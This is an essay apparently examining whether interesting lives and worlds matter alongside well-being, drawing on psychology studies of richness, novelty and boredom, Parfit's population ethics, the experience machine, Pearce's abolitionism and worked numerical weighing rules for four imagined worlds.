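The largest recent study mostly supports a link between richness and feeling well. *Psychological richness as a distinct dimension of well-being* (Konishi, Kimura and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 11,041 people in Japan on richness, health and mood. After adjusting for life satisfaction, sense of meaning, age, gender, marital status and income, people one standard deviation higher in richness scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on positive mood and on confidence in coping with problems. They also scored slightly lower on negative mood.

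Some of these results are close to circular. The scale for positive mood includes the question "Do you feel your life is interesting?", and the scale for negative mood includes one about whether life is boring. Someone who has just called her life rich and unusual will probably say it is interesting and not boring. This objection applies less to the coping result.

Konishi and colleagues also report possible downsides, since people with richer lives had more physical complaints and seemed more isolated. The link with physical complaints is tiny, at 0.02 standard deviations, and a sample of 11,041 can make even a negligible difference statistically significant. The link with isolation is 0.05, and the scale behind it has only three questions. One asks whether people wish they had more friends, and a sociable person could easily say yes.

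In *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, Oishi and Cha (2026) looked for the emotions that mark different kinds of life by asking 158 American students and 435 American adults how often they had felt each of 100 emotions in the past month. Happy lives were associated with happiness, satisfaction and little regret. Psychologically rich lives were associated with grief in both groups, and also with delight among the students and thrill among the adults. They suggest that grief fits a rich life because losing someone changes a person's relationships and identity.

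The evidence about grief is mixed. In the main statistical model, its weight was very small for the students and zero for the adults. But grief often turned up when the researchers reran the analysis on resampled data, and a separate calculation gave a probability above 99% that it belongs in the adults' model. The list of 100 emotions also left out interest, surprise and awe, which seem the most obviously relevant to an interesting life.

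If grief does enrich a life, it is hard to treat richness as simply good for people, because a widow may come to see the world completely differently and still be much worse off. Kashdan makes the same point about starvation and war, which also bring new experiences and perspectives. He cites critics who accuse the theory's supporters of assuming that everyone would benefit from richness because some people value it. His own example is a contented monk who has kept the same hours in the same stone room for decades, and an adventurer's enthusiasm for her own life is no evidence that he is missing anything.

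These critics have also reanalysed the original questionnaire data, in a draft that Kashdan says has not yet been peer reviewed. They found that the questionnaire measured four or five loosely related things, where Oishi's team had assumed it measured one. The statements about novelty and those about boredom formed separate groups. They did find that richness was distinct from openness to experience, the personality trait it most resembles.

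The 2019 data offer weak evidence that novelty and boredom are separate. In the large American sample, the single underlying score accounted for less than 8% of the variation in answers to each of the four negatively worded statements, and Oishi and colleagues proposed a 12-item version without them. People often misread negatively worded statements, so the wording may be to blame. But if novelty and boredom are separate, a life can have very little novelty without being boring. Kashdan's monk and the meditators in the Pod may live like that.

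### Variety and everyday mood

Remembering a whole life is hard, so some researchers measure variety as it happens. Heller, Shi and colleagues (2020) tracked the phones of young adults in New York and Miami for three to four months and asked them about their mood every other day (*Association between real-world experiential diversity and positive affect*). The analysis covered 122 people, averaging about 23 years old.

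The researchers scored each day by its roaming entropy. If *p*ⱼ is the share of the day a person spends at location *j*, and *n* is the number of possible locations, the score is

−Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ ÷ log *n*.

Someone who stays at home all day scores zero. Dividing by log *n* only rescales the score. Before that division, using base-2 logarithms, a day split equally between two places scores 1 and a day split equally between four scores 2.

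People reported better moods on days with higher roaming entropy, even after the researchers allowed for distance travelled, weather and day of the week. The number of places a person had not yet visited during the study predicted mood even better. When both measures were in the same model, only the number of new places predicted good mood, which suggests that novelty matters more than moving about.

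The effect is small. The published statistics imply a correlation of roughly 0.04 between roaming entropy and mood once the other factors are held constant, and about 0.08 for new places. Almost all of the variation in people's moods had other causes. People seem to have enjoyed varied days slightly more, but roaming entropy did not predict how nervous, upset or irritable they felt.

The order of events gives some clue about causes. Visiting more new places one day predicted a better mood the next, and a good mood one day predicted more new places the next. Heller and colleagues interpret this as a loop in which each encourages the other. But something else, such as a visiting friend or a few days off, could also improve people's moods and take them to new places for several days running. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign people to varied or routine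 days. According to a newspaper column excerpted by the Association for Psychological Science, a second study from the same group had similar results, but it also tracked phone locations and so would have the same weakness.

### Boredom and electric shocks

Even if variety is only mildly pleasant, its absence might be very unpleasant. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues. People first rated how pleasant several things were, including an electric shock. They then had to entertain themselves with their own thoughts for 15 minutes, and could press a button to get the shock again. Wilson's team concluded that many people found being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant that they shocked themselves.

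Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, drew a different conclusion from the same data. Of the participants, 57% never pressed the shock button, and only 17% pressed it more than twice. A shock lasts a second or two, so nearly everybody spent nearly the whole session thinking. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014), in *Would you fund this movie?*, replied that they too had expected people to enjoy their thoughts, and were surprised that people did not enjoy thinking very much even when they had time to prepare and could choose their topics.

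Later experiments confirm that people press the button but cast doubt on the idea that they do it mainly to escape bad thoughts. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* reports that between 63% and 89% of participants gave themselves shocks. In one experiment, the researchers helped some people think pleasant thoughts and others think unpleasant ones. The second group enjoyed the session less, as intended, but the difference in how many shocks the two groups took was not statistically significant. If escape were the main motive, the second group should have pressed the button more.

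Perhaps they just wanted something to happen. The experiments would still be evidence about boredom, though of a milder kind than Wilson's team suggested. Most people will sit quietly for a quarter of an hour if they have to, and many will accept a brief pain to break it up. We also can't infer much from fifteen minutes about a lifetime, or about people such as monks who have practised sitting still.

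### When curiosity makes people worse off

Curiosity can lead people to choose pain even when they have other things to do. In *The Pandora Effect* (2016), Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan describe experiments in which people waited beside trick pens, some of which gave an electric shock when clicked. People clicked more pens when they did not know which ones would shock them, although finding out was of no practical use. Hsee and Ruan argue that people want to resolve uncertainty for its own sake, even when they expect to dislike what they find.

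At least for a hedonist, this is a real but small conflict between curiosity and well-being. The shocks were mild and brief, and the searchers who kept returning to a region of random images in the experiment by Modirshanechi's team lost only time. It is harder to say how much curiosity harms people outside the laboratory, where it might lead someone to read an ex-partner's messages or try a dangerous drug, but might equally lead them to a new career.

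People sometimes knowingly choose discomfort. Kashdan describes a 2025 paper in *Psychology & Marketing* that reports ten studies of consumers. Those seeking psychological richness leaned towards unpleasant experiences because they saw suffering as a way to grow, though this belief doesn't show that they did grow.

Interest and enjoyment can also differ when no pain is involved. Oishi and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Paul Silvia and others in which people found new and complex paintings, poems and shapes more interesting but less enjoyable than simple or familiar ones. This is compatible with the moderately positive correlations for whole lives, since a difficult novel may be unpleasant to read but a source of satisfaction months later. The correlations may also arise because people with comfortable lives find it easier to take on difficult novels.

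### Is interest a luxury?

Some people think interestingness is like a luxury good, which people spend a growing share of their income on as they get richer. On this view, interestingness matters only to those who are no longer suffering. A man with a kidney stone, for example, wants the pain to stop and does not care whether his afternoon is interesting. If this is true in general, a society should relieve misery before boredom.

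Oishi and colleagues raised the same possibility and looked at social class. Class had almost no correlation with richness among the American online workers (0.04). Among the students, it predicted life satisfaction but had no detectable effect on richness once the researchers allowed for personality and other background. In the two larger samples the correlations with richness were about 0.2, which is modest and close to the 0.17 that an earlier review of many studies found between social position and happiness. On these figures, happiness depends on money at least as much as an interesting life does, perhaps because some sources of interest, such as library books, cost less than a secure home.

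The luxury claim, however, is about wanting an interesting life rather than having one, so the nine-country survey is more relevant. Singapore had the lowest share of people choosing richness and Germany the highest, though both countries are wealthy. India and Angola, which are much poorer, fell in between. Nine countries are too few to estimate the effect of national income, but these results show no sign that people start to want interesting lives once their country is rich.

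Research on meaning is also evidence against the idea that comfort has to come first. Most people in Sierra Leone report meaningful lives, even though most do not report happy ones. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* cites a finding that people in the happiest societies report less meaning than people in moderately happy ones, with a correlation of −0.33. Meaning differs from richness, though, since people often find it in prayer and other routines that contain little novelty.

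None of these studies tests a case like the man with the kidney stone. The Indian participants were online workers who answered in English, and hardly anybody in these samples is likely to have been starving or under fire. The claim may well be true of acute suffering. But urgency is a poor guide to importance. Someone who cannot breathe wants air more than friends, but that doesn't make friendship a luxury. The case for relieving severe suffering first is still strong because such suffering is so bad, and it doesn't depend on whether the sufferer would like a more interesting life.

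### How far comfort and novelty conflict

For most people in ordinary circumstances, the conflict between novelty and well-being within a single life looks mild. If richness and life satisfaction both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.48 between them implies that about two-thirds of people with above-average richness also have above-average life satisfaction. Small doses of novelty, such as visiting an unfamiliar neighbourhood, seem to improve people's moods slightly, if at all. Someone who wanted to make a typical bored office worker happier could reasonably suggest more variety.

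The remaining third have richer lives than average but are less satisfied. Natalya, with her seedy motels, may be one of them. The conflict is also sharper in particular choices than in whole lives, because a person has to choose between the safe job and the strange one before she knows how either will turn out. When researchers make people choose between happiness, meaning and richness, more than four in five choose happiness or meaning in every country studied.

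People differ a good deal in how they would want such conflicts settled. Those who score high on openness to experience tend to report richer, more interesting lives (a correlation of 0.47 among the American adults), but an earlier review found almost no link between openness and life satisfaction (0.03). A policy that gave everyone the same amount of novelty would therefore suit some people badly, and we cannot tell which people from the averages in these studies.

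All of these subjects are present-day people, and most are young or live in wealthy countries. They chose between happiness and richness in a world where people still lose jobs and fall ill, so many may have picked comfort because they could not count on it. People who had been safe for two hundred years might choose differently. They might also have experienced far more novelty than any student on a semester abroad, and the mood studies lasted a few months at most. If a technologically mature society could alter people's capacity for boredom, a correlation measured in people today would be a poor guide to what its members need.

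## Whether interestingness matters apart from well-being

Suppose a technologically mature society could make people just as happy in a monotonous world as in a varied one. Some people would still think the varied world was better. If they are right, interestingness has a value that psychologists cannot measure by asking people how their lives are going. The main arguments for this view come from Derek Parfit's work on population and Robert Nozick's experience machine.

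### Why the vast world repels people

Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion follows from the total view by addition. If ten billion people have excellent lives worth 100 units each, their world is worth a trillion units. A world of two trillion people whose lives are worth 1 unit each is twice as good. Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, compares the larger population to a vast heap of milk bottles, which can hold more milk than a few full bottles even if each contains a single drop. Like most people, he found the conclusion very hard to accept.

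One explanation is that the vast world is monotonous as well as barely good, so people may dislike the monotony but blame the low quality of life. If that were the whole explanation, they should not mind a vast world of barely good lives that were full of variety.

Parfit considered a similar case, a version of the vast world in which the best things in life survive but are so rare that each person has one great experience and otherwise only muzak and potatoes. He found this world less repugnant, but still found it hard to believe that it was better than one with ten billion excellent lives. So at least for him, the loss of the best things explains only part of the repugnance, and the rest seems to come from how little each person has.

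Boredom can't explain it either. Any boredom that makes the inhabitants' lives worse is already counted in the figure of 1 unit. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, removes boredom almost entirely by supposing that the inhabitants have much simpler minds than ours. Some political prisoners have lived fairly good lives in solitary confinement, and people like us might compose long poems in their heads. A lizard basking in the sun doesn't do this and presumably doesn't miss it. Anyone who objects to a world of such creatures because it is monotonous has to say that monotony is bad even when it bothers nobody there.

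*Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* defends total views and argues that the conclusion does not seem repugnant in some instances. A reader who imagines lives in a quiet monastery, with small pleasures and no pain, may well agree.

### Losing the best things in life

Parfit's own explanation was perfectionism, the view that losing one of the best things in life can make a change bad even if the people affected benefit overall. He imagined a series of worlds in which the best-off lose a little at each step and many worse-off people gain much more. Mozart's music disappears at one step, Haydn's at the next, and Venice and Verona later. Perfectionists can object to the loss of Mozart, but they can't plausibly object near the end of the series, when the best thing left is a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*.

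This view has trouble with small differences. Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, other composers are nearly as good as Haydn, and so on down to muzak. If more people can make up for each small loss, it seems that enough people can make up for all of them together. In 1986 Parfit admitted that perfectionism sometimes seemed crazy to him, but he saw no other way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

Thirty years later, Parfit replied that such comparisons are often imprecise. For example, a career as a doctor might be neither better nor worse than either of two careers as a writer, even though one of the writing careers is slightly more successful and therefore better than the other. Similarly, each world in the series might be neither better nor worse than the one before, and yet the last could be clearly worse than the first. This allowed Parfit to say that every barely good life adds value,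 and that the amount added never shrinks as the number of lives grows, but that no number of such lives makes up for losing the best lives.

He applied this view to a case in which both the total and the distribution of well-being count against the better world:

| World | Population | Well-being per person |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | *N* people | 200 |
| | A million times *N* people | 1 |
| Y | The same total number as Alpha | 2 |

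World Y has about twice as much well-being as Alpha, distributed equally. Parfit nevertheless thought Alpha was better, because nobody at level 2 has any art, science, deep love or friendship. He left open which world people should create if they had the choice. On one version of his view, they should create Y, even though it is worse, because it does more for the people in it. Someone who values interestingness could likewise hold that an interesting world is better without thinking that anyone may bring it about at other people's expense.

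But perfectionism only partly supports the view that interestingness matters. Parfit's best things include creative work, but also love and moral goodness, and none of them has to be new. People who listened to Mozart every evening for a million years would keep one of the best things, but their world might be very monotonous. A world full of ingenious crimes could be fascinating without containing much that Parfit would want to save. His best things are also experiences, activities and relationships, which need somebody to have them, so they don't help to show that an intricate universe without minds would be good.

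### The experience machine

Many philosophers think Nozick's experience machine refutes hedonism, because they expect people to refuse it. Most people do refuse his original offer. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of the 79 students given that offer preferred reality.

Their answers may reflect status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for keeping things as they are. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by asking students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave. Many wanted to stay, particularly if their real life was in a maximum-security prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that only 13% chose reality, but this figure comes from the prison version alone (3 of 24 students).

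Weijers then asked about a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had most of his best experiences there. A small majority thought Boris should choose the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that the scenario made the machine far more enjoyable than reality. He asked 81 people about a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 chose reality for him.

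In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) later surveyed American online workers on whether they should enter a machine themselves. He told some that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines, so they could not stay together by refusing.

| Scenario | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|
| Nozick's original offer | 16% |
| Already in a machine; real life is in prison | 87% |
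| Already in a machine; real life is as a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
| Boris, with the machine much more enjoyable | 55% |
| Boris, with both lives equally happy | 10% |
| Online workers choosing for themselves | 42% |
| The same, after family and friends have entered machines | 68% |

Rowland suggests that many people value both reality and pleasure but give more weight to pleasure. That fits the answers about prison and Monaco and the difference between the two versions of Boris. Much of reality's appeal may also come from other people, since the share choosing the machine rose by 26 percentage points once family and friends were out of reach. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may influence these choices.

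Rowland's result also has a weakness, because he did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a severe mistake. It may not have changed the result much, since people also explained their answers and only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference. A more serious problem is that people could choose reality for Boris without giving him any less pleasure. Someone who was 99% sure that only pleasure matters should still choose reality for him, in case she was wrong. The 90% who chose reality may therefore give it very little weight.

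The bigger difficulty with using the experience machine to test whether interestingness matters is that life inside it is not dull. Nozick's user can have the experience of reading an interesting book, and Weijers described the experiences in his machine as more varied than those outside it. If interest is a quality of experience, as Besser believes, the machine can provide as much of it as anyone wants. People who refuse to plug in may even be giving up a more interesting life for a real one. Their refusal is some evidence against hedonism, and so leaves room for other values, but it doesn't show that interestingness is one of them.

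A better test would compare two real, equally happy lives for Boris, one eventful and one repetitive. Researchers could ask which life was better for Boris and, separately, which made the world better.

### Testing the four worlds

The total view favours Galactic Westeros over the Pod, so a hedonist who cares nothing for intrigue or art could prefer Westeros for its greater total happiness. People who would rather Westeros existed are therefore not necessarily choosing interestingness over happiness. If Westeros has a trillion people with lives worth 1 unit on average, and the Pod has 100,000 meditators with lives worth 1,000 units each, then Westeros contains a trillion units of well-being and the Pod contains 100 million, so Westeros has 10,000 times as much. The Pod would have more only if its average were over ten million times higher than that of Westeros.

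The comparison would be more informative if both worlds had a trillion people. The total view would then strongly favour the Pod, so anyone who still preferred Westeros would need another reason. I suspect fewer people would prefer Westeros in that case, especially since a trillion people would miss out on bliss.

Comparing Westeros with Muzak and Potatoes removes most of this problem, because their populations and average well-being are similar. But well-being is distributed very differently in the two worlds. In Muzak and Potatoes, everyone might be at level 1. In Westeros, half the people might be at 52 and the other half at −50, which also averages 1 but means that half of them have lives worse than nothing. Someone might choose Muzak and Potatoes to avoid those bad lives, even if she found Westeros far more interesting. A perfectionist might choose Westeros for its excellent lives, without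 caring whether the world as a whole was interesting.

We could try to match the worlds person by person. For every duke delighted by a successful plot, a duller world could have a man equally delighted by a hot bath, and for every slave it could have someone who suffers equally from toothache. The two worlds would then have the same distribution of well-being, but people might still prefer the dull one because it avoids the injustice of slavery.

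The cleanest comparison may be between two versions of Muzak and Potatoes in which everyone is at level 1 and nobody suffers. In one version a trillion lives are all alike, while in the other each life is different. The inhabitants never meet, so they get no pleasure from the variety. Many people would probably prefer the varied version, which would be hard to explain by well-being. As with Rowland's Boris, though, they would give up nothing by choosing it. To find out whether variety matters much to them, we would have to lower everyone in the varied world to 0.9 and ask whether they still preferred it.

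### The hedonist reply and Mill's higher pleasures

Hedonists can accept that people prefer interesting worlds and still deny that interestingness is good in itself. People get bored, so a monotonous life is usually unpleasant. When they imagine the Pod, they may imagine sitting there for a week themselves, even though the description says its inhabitants are in bliss. There is some evidence that people make this kind of mistake. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of the people who refused the experience machine in Weijers's study seemed to reject something the description had told them to assume. Weijers notes that some of their answers overlooked how surprising life in the machine would feel.

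This reply explains our reaction to the Pod better than our reaction to the varied version of Muzak and Potatoes, where each life is stipulated to have the same level of well-being and variety is a fact about the population. A hedonist has to say that people are wrong to prefer the varied version, or that they are assuming some small benefit without noticing.

Mill called some pleasures higher because he considered them better in quality. To decide which of two pleasures is higher, he proposed asking people who know both well. If nearly all of them would refuse to give up one for any amount of the other, that one is higher. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that a difference in quality must really be a difference in quantity, in which case enough basking in the sun would be worth more than reading Shakespeare.

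Parfit defended a view like Mill's by denying that all good things lie on one scale. He imagined choosing between a Century of Ecstasy, a hundred years of extremely high quality, and a Drab Eternity of muzak and potatoes. Each day of the eternity would have the same small value for him, so on a single scale its total value would eventually exceed the century's. He thought the century would be better for him however long the drab life lasted. This case has the advantage of involving only one person, so judgements about it don't depend on how many people exist. But it contrasts ecstasy with drabness, and someone could have a century of ecstasy by meditating in the Pod.

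Mill's test might not favour interestingness either. The best judges would be people who know both the deepest meditative bliss and the pleasure of a difficult book, and few people do. If they preferred the bliss, Mill would have to rank the Pod above the library. His view also covers only pleasures, so it cannot explain why an astronomer's cold, frustrating night at the telescope might be worth having.

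### A spectator's taste

Another reply is that people who value interesting worlds mistake their own taste for something good about those worlds. Curiosity presumably helped our ancestors find food and notice danger, so natural selection would have favoured it whether or not interesting worlds were better. Our attraction to such worlds is therefore weak evidence that they are better.

Natural selection also shaped pleasure, and few people conclude that pleasure is worthless. Hedonists can answer that we know pleasure is good from feeling it. Besser gives the same answer for interesting experiences, so the argument from evolution doesn't obviously favour pleasure over interest. But this answer doesn't help someone who thinks that a world is better for being intricate even if nobody in it finds it interesting, because that judgement comes entirely from imagining the world from outside.

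Fiction makes that person's judgement less reliable. *Game of Thrones* is enjoyable partly because nobody in it is really hurt. If what we value is the enjoyment of following the story, a book provides it without a real Westeros. Someone who wants the real thing has to explain what the suffering of actual slaves adds. She could reply, plausibly, that real love and courage are worth more than fictional ones, but that is a reason to want love and courage rather than slavery.

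We can remove the spectator by asking people which world they would enter without knowing who they would be. In the version of Westeros described above, they would have an even chance of a life at −50, and I expect most would choose the certainty of muzak and potatoes. Parfit objected to ranking whole worlds this way. The method works badly when populations differ in size, because the chooser has to assume that she will exist in either world. That problem is less serious here because the populations are about the same size, but the choice may still reflect people's fear of a terrible life rather than the value of the world.

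### When some people suffer for others' interest

The fairness objection is that the slaves in Westeros suffer for drama that other people enjoy. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan says that he would return his ticket to a world whose final harmony depended on the torture of a child. He objects that nobody has the right to bring about harmony in this way, however great it was.

In a world Parfit calls Roller-Coaster Z, everyone enjoys all the good things in life but also suffers so much that their lives are barely worth living. He sets this world aside without judging it. It avoids the unfairness of Westeros, because everyone who suffers for the drama also enjoys some of it. People might reasonably disagree about whether they would want such a life.

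Some philosophers try to turn Westeros into a case of this kind by arguing that all conscious beings are one subject. On that view, the same subject experiences both the duke's life and the slave's. The writer Alan Watts made the idea attractive by asking what you would do if you could dream any life you liked each night. He thought you would start with pleasure, then want surprises and risks, and finally choose the life you are living now.

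Watts may be right that people would tire of total control, but a dreamer who chose an adventure would probably not choose forty years as a galley slave. The slave in Westeros also has no memory of choosing and cannot wake up. If the view that everyone is the same dreamer is false, a society that relied on it would be allowing terrible suffering that nothing makes up for. Anyone unsure about the view therefore has good reason to treat people as separate.

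Perfectionism does not justify Westeros either. Parfit rejected the view, which he associated with Nietzsche, that preventing great suffering always matters less than creating or preserving the best things. He avoided a conflict between the two by assuming that nobody suffered greatly in the worlds he was comparing. In his later paper, he added that each additional life full of suffering matters no less, however many such lives there already are. If half the people in Westeros have lives worse than nothing, it is hard to see how his view could favour Westeros.

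### Useful and useless suffering

Some people who reject Westeros still think the best amount of suffering is more than zero. They distinguish suffering that deepens a life from suffering that serves no purpose. Training for a race hurts, and starting a company can be gruelling, but both can be worthwhile. An example of purposeless suffering is a man who slips and becomes paralysed, spends two years in hospital and dies alone, without anyone learning anything from it.

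The distinction is useful, although it is hard to apply in advance. A bereavement may change one person for the better and ruin another. Even in the good cases, the suffering may only be necessary for something else, rather than valuable in itself. A runner who could get the same fitness and sense of achievement without sore legs might be glad to, or she might feel that the run no longer counted as an achievement. The pain itself seems to be part of what she values only in the second case.

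A more surprising claim is that useless suffering must also remain possible. One argument is that "meaningful suffering" would be an empty phrase if all suffering were meaningful. But people can understand a concept without current examples of it. If the police destroyed every forged banknote, the remaining notes would still be genuine, and people would still know what a forgery was. Similarly, a society without useless suffering could learn about it from history books. Even if people did lose the distinction, preserving it would hardly justify leaving someone paralysed.

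Another argument compares life to poker, where players sometimes get a terrible hand through no fault of their own, but the game would be duller if every hand were equally good. However, people choose to play poker and can limit their losses. The comparison supports allowing some bad luck, such as a failed harvest at a gardening club, but not misfortunes as severe as paralysis.

The number of people who play also matters. A one-in-a-million chance of disaster is nearly a mere possibility for one person, but in a population of a trillion, about a million people would suffer the disaster. A society that large can't keep the risk real and also expect that nobody will ever be harmed.

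The most appealing argument is that pointless suffering gives people something worth fighting. The campaign against malaria, for example, is a heroic story that could not exist without malaria. But if the disease makes heroism possible, its victims' suffering is not completely pointless, because it benefits the doctors and those who admire them. A child who dies of malaria gets nothing from it, so the fairness objection applies again. The doctors would presumably be horrified if someone released infected mosquitoes to give their successors a disease to fight.

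These arguments do support the weaker conclusion that some worthwhile activities need a real chance of failure, and that failure can hurt. A mathematician who knew she would prove every theorem she attempted would lose much of the excitement. To keep it, she needs some risk of wasting a year on a false lead, but not a risk of going blind.

### Gradients of bliss

The philosopher David Pearce would go further and abolish all suffering, in animals as well as people. He proposes using biotechnology to redesign the nervous system so that even the worst moments of life are pleasant. People would still have better and worse days, which he calls gradients of bliss.

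An obvious worry is that suffering is useful. Pain makes people take their hands off hot stoves, and disappointment helps them notice that a plan has failed. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a rare genetic mutation, feels almost no pain or anxiety, and she has sometimes noticed a burn only when she smelled it. Pearce replies that differences between states guide behaviour, and that these differences can remain even if every state feels good. Suppose someone's moods range from −10 to +10, and biotechnology raises each of them by 20, so that they range from +10 to +30. Touching a hot stove would still feel 20 points worse than the best alternative, so the person would still have a reason to pull their hand away.

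If this works, Pearce's gradients of bliss could produce a world closer to Pala than to the Pod. People could still be curious, because solving a problem would feel better than being stuck on it, and they could still want things, compete and fail. Such a world is a possible counterexample to the assumption that abolishing suffering would make life boring.

It is uncertain whether a life entirely above zero would work. A drop from great happiness to mild happiness may not feel urgent enough to make someone run from a fire. People might also get used to their new range, so that +10 felt neutral or even bad. Pearce hopes to prevent this by changing the biology that sets people's usual mood, but nobody has tested whether such a life would keep its variety and its warnings. Cameron's case shows that a person can live with very little pain, but her unnoticed burns are a reason to build a replacement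 warning signal before removing pain.

Even if the signals survived, critics argue that tragedy would disappear, along with the experience behind the blues, Dostoevsky's novels and the spirituals that enslaved people sang. The recordings and books would still exist, but people who had never felt despair might not fully understand them. Parfit worried about this kind of loss when he imagined a world without Mozart.

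The size of the loss depends partly on whether grief has to feel bad. A man in Pearce's world could lose his wife, know that nothing would replace her, and fall from +30 to +10. He would miss her and might write a song about it. Critics may feel that someone who was still happy at her funeral had not understood what he had lost. People seem divided about this kind of trade. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with a pill that gives people pleasant experiences, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 53% favoured the pill and 29% favoured the machine. The encyclopedia explains that the pill leaves a person's view of the world intact, but her feelings no longer fit her situation. That is close to the choice Pearce offers, although a survey about one pill can't show how people would feel about redesigning everyone.

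The case for keeping tragedy is weakest where the suffering is worst. Hardly anyone would accept slavery in return for more spirituals, and people who admire the songs usually admire the singers for enduring something that should never have happened. If the changes in Pearce's world were voluntary, a person who wants to feel grief in full could keep that capacity. Preserving it in someone else, such as a child or an animal who would only suffer from it and make no art, is much harder to defend.

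## Rules for weighing the two, with worked numbers

Someone who thinks both well-being and interestingness matter still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. She could use several rules, which give different results for the four worlds. To compare the rules, we can assume the worlds have equal populations, so that Westeros gets no credit for its size, and give each world one score out of 100 for well-being and another for interestingness. The scores are made up to illustrate how the rules work.

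| World | Average well-being | Interestingness |
|---|---|---|
| The Pod | 90 | 5 |
| Pala | 80 | 75 |
| Muzak and Potatoes | 2 | 2 |
| Galactic Westeros | 2 | 95 |

### Weighted sums

The simplest rule is a weighted sum. A person chooses a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for interestingness, gives the rest to well-being, and adds:

score = (1 − *w*) × well-being + *w* × interestingness.

| *w* | The Pod | Pala | Muzak and Potatoes | Westeros | Best world |
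|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 80 | 2 | 2 | The Pod |
| 0.1 | 81.5 | 79.5 | 2 | 11.3 | The Pod |
| 0.3 | 64.5 | 78.5 | 2 | 29.9 | Pala |
| 0.6 | 39 | 77 | 2 | 57.8 | Pala |
| 0.9 | 13.5 | 75.5 | 2 | 85.7 | Westeros |

Pala overtakes the Pod when *w* is about 0.13. Pala has 10 fewer points of well-being than the Pod and 70 more points of interestingness, so anyone who prefers the Pod must think that a point of well-being is worth more than seven points of interestingness. Westeros overtakes the Pod at about 0.49, where a point of well-being and a point of interestingness are worth nearly the same. Westeros overtakes Pala only at about 0.80, where a person would give up almost four points of well-being for one point of interestingness.

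Pala ranks first over such a wide range of weights that people with very different weights could agree to build it. They would disagree more if Pala were impossible and they had to choose between the Pod and Westeros.

A weight means little without its scale. If we halved every interestingness score, Pala would overtake the Pod at a weight of 0.22 instead of 0.13. Someone with a weight of 0.2 would then switch from Pala to the Pod, although nothing about the worlds had changed. Asking people how much comfort they would give up for a particular change, such as keeping an observatory open, is therefore more useful than asking them for a weight.

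A weighted sum also gives every point of well-being the same weight. A fall from 90 to 80 lowers the sum as much as a fall from 12 to 2, but most people would consider the second fall much worse.

### Products

Multiplying the two scores avoids this problem. Pala gets 6,000, the Pod 450, Westeros 190, and Muzak and Potatoes 4. Pala ranks first because it does well on both scores. Halving every interestingness score would halve every product and leave the ranking unchanged.

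But a product is very sensitive to scores near zero. If average well-being in Westeros were 5 instead of 2, its product would be 475 and Westeros would score higher than the Pod, yet nobody could measure a galaxy's happiness precisely enough to tell 2 from 5. If the average were −1, the product would be −95, and making Westeros more interesting would lower its score further.

A product also depends on where we draw the boundaries. Suppose half of a galaxy is like the Pod and the other half like Westeros. Its average scores are 46 and 50, which gives a product of 2,300, about five times the Pod's. Yet nobody in either half is happier than before or has anything more interesting to do. If we multiply within each half first and average the results, we get only 320.

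The oddest implication is that a world with no interestingness would score zero however happy its people were, even though their happiness would still be good for them. A milder rule would multiply well-being by a number from 0.5 for the dullest possible world to 1 for the most interesting, so that dullness could remove at most half of a world's value. The Pod then scores about 47, Pala 70 and Westeros 2. This rule suits someone who thinks interestingness makes good lives better but can't make up for bad ones.

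### A well-being floor

*God Mode is Boring*, the essay that introduced the four worlds, claims that most people would rather have Westeros exist than the Pod. If that preference held for equal populations, their *w* would have to be above 0.49 on the scores used here. The essay also says that interestingness doesn't justify suffering, and that the world today has far too much misery for the interest it yields. No single weight is consistent with both opinions, because with any weight high enough to favour Westeros, enough drama would also outweigh a slave's misery.

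A well-being floor is a minimum level below which a society may not let anybody fall, whatever it gains elsewhere. If the floor is zero, where a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it, Westeros fails because its slaves are below zero, however much weight interestingness gets. At a weight of 0.9 on interestingness, a weighted sum alone picks Westeros, but a weighted sum with the floor picks Pala. The floor has to apply to each person, because average well-being in Westeros is 2, which would pass.

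Muzak and Potatoes also passes a floor of zero, though it would fail a floor of 10. A floor only rules out some worlds, so people need another rule to choose among the rest.

Taken literally, a floor may rule out every option, because in a population of a trillion, accidents and illness will push somebody below any level we choose. A workable version would have to govern what a society permits and how it responds when people fall below the floor. It could forbid slavery, and require the society to help those people before it spends anything on observatories. The duty to help probably has to end where help stops working, since one patient with an incurable disease might otherwise use unlimited resources while getting hardly any better.

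### Counting repeats for less

The rules so far take a world's interestingness as given. A repeat discount builds it up from individual experiences, by making each further copy of the same experience add less value than the one before. Suppose an experience is worth 1 the first time and each repeat is worth 0.9 of the one before. Endless repeats then add up to

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10.

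A thousand different experiences worth 0.5 each add up to 500, because none repeats another. Without the discount for repetition, a thousand repeats of the better experience would be worth more, at 1,000.

The discount doesn't rule out all repetition. Someone with time for 1,000 experiences should have her favourite seven times, because the seventh is still worth 0.53. The eighth is worth only 0.48, so she should spend the other 993 on different things.

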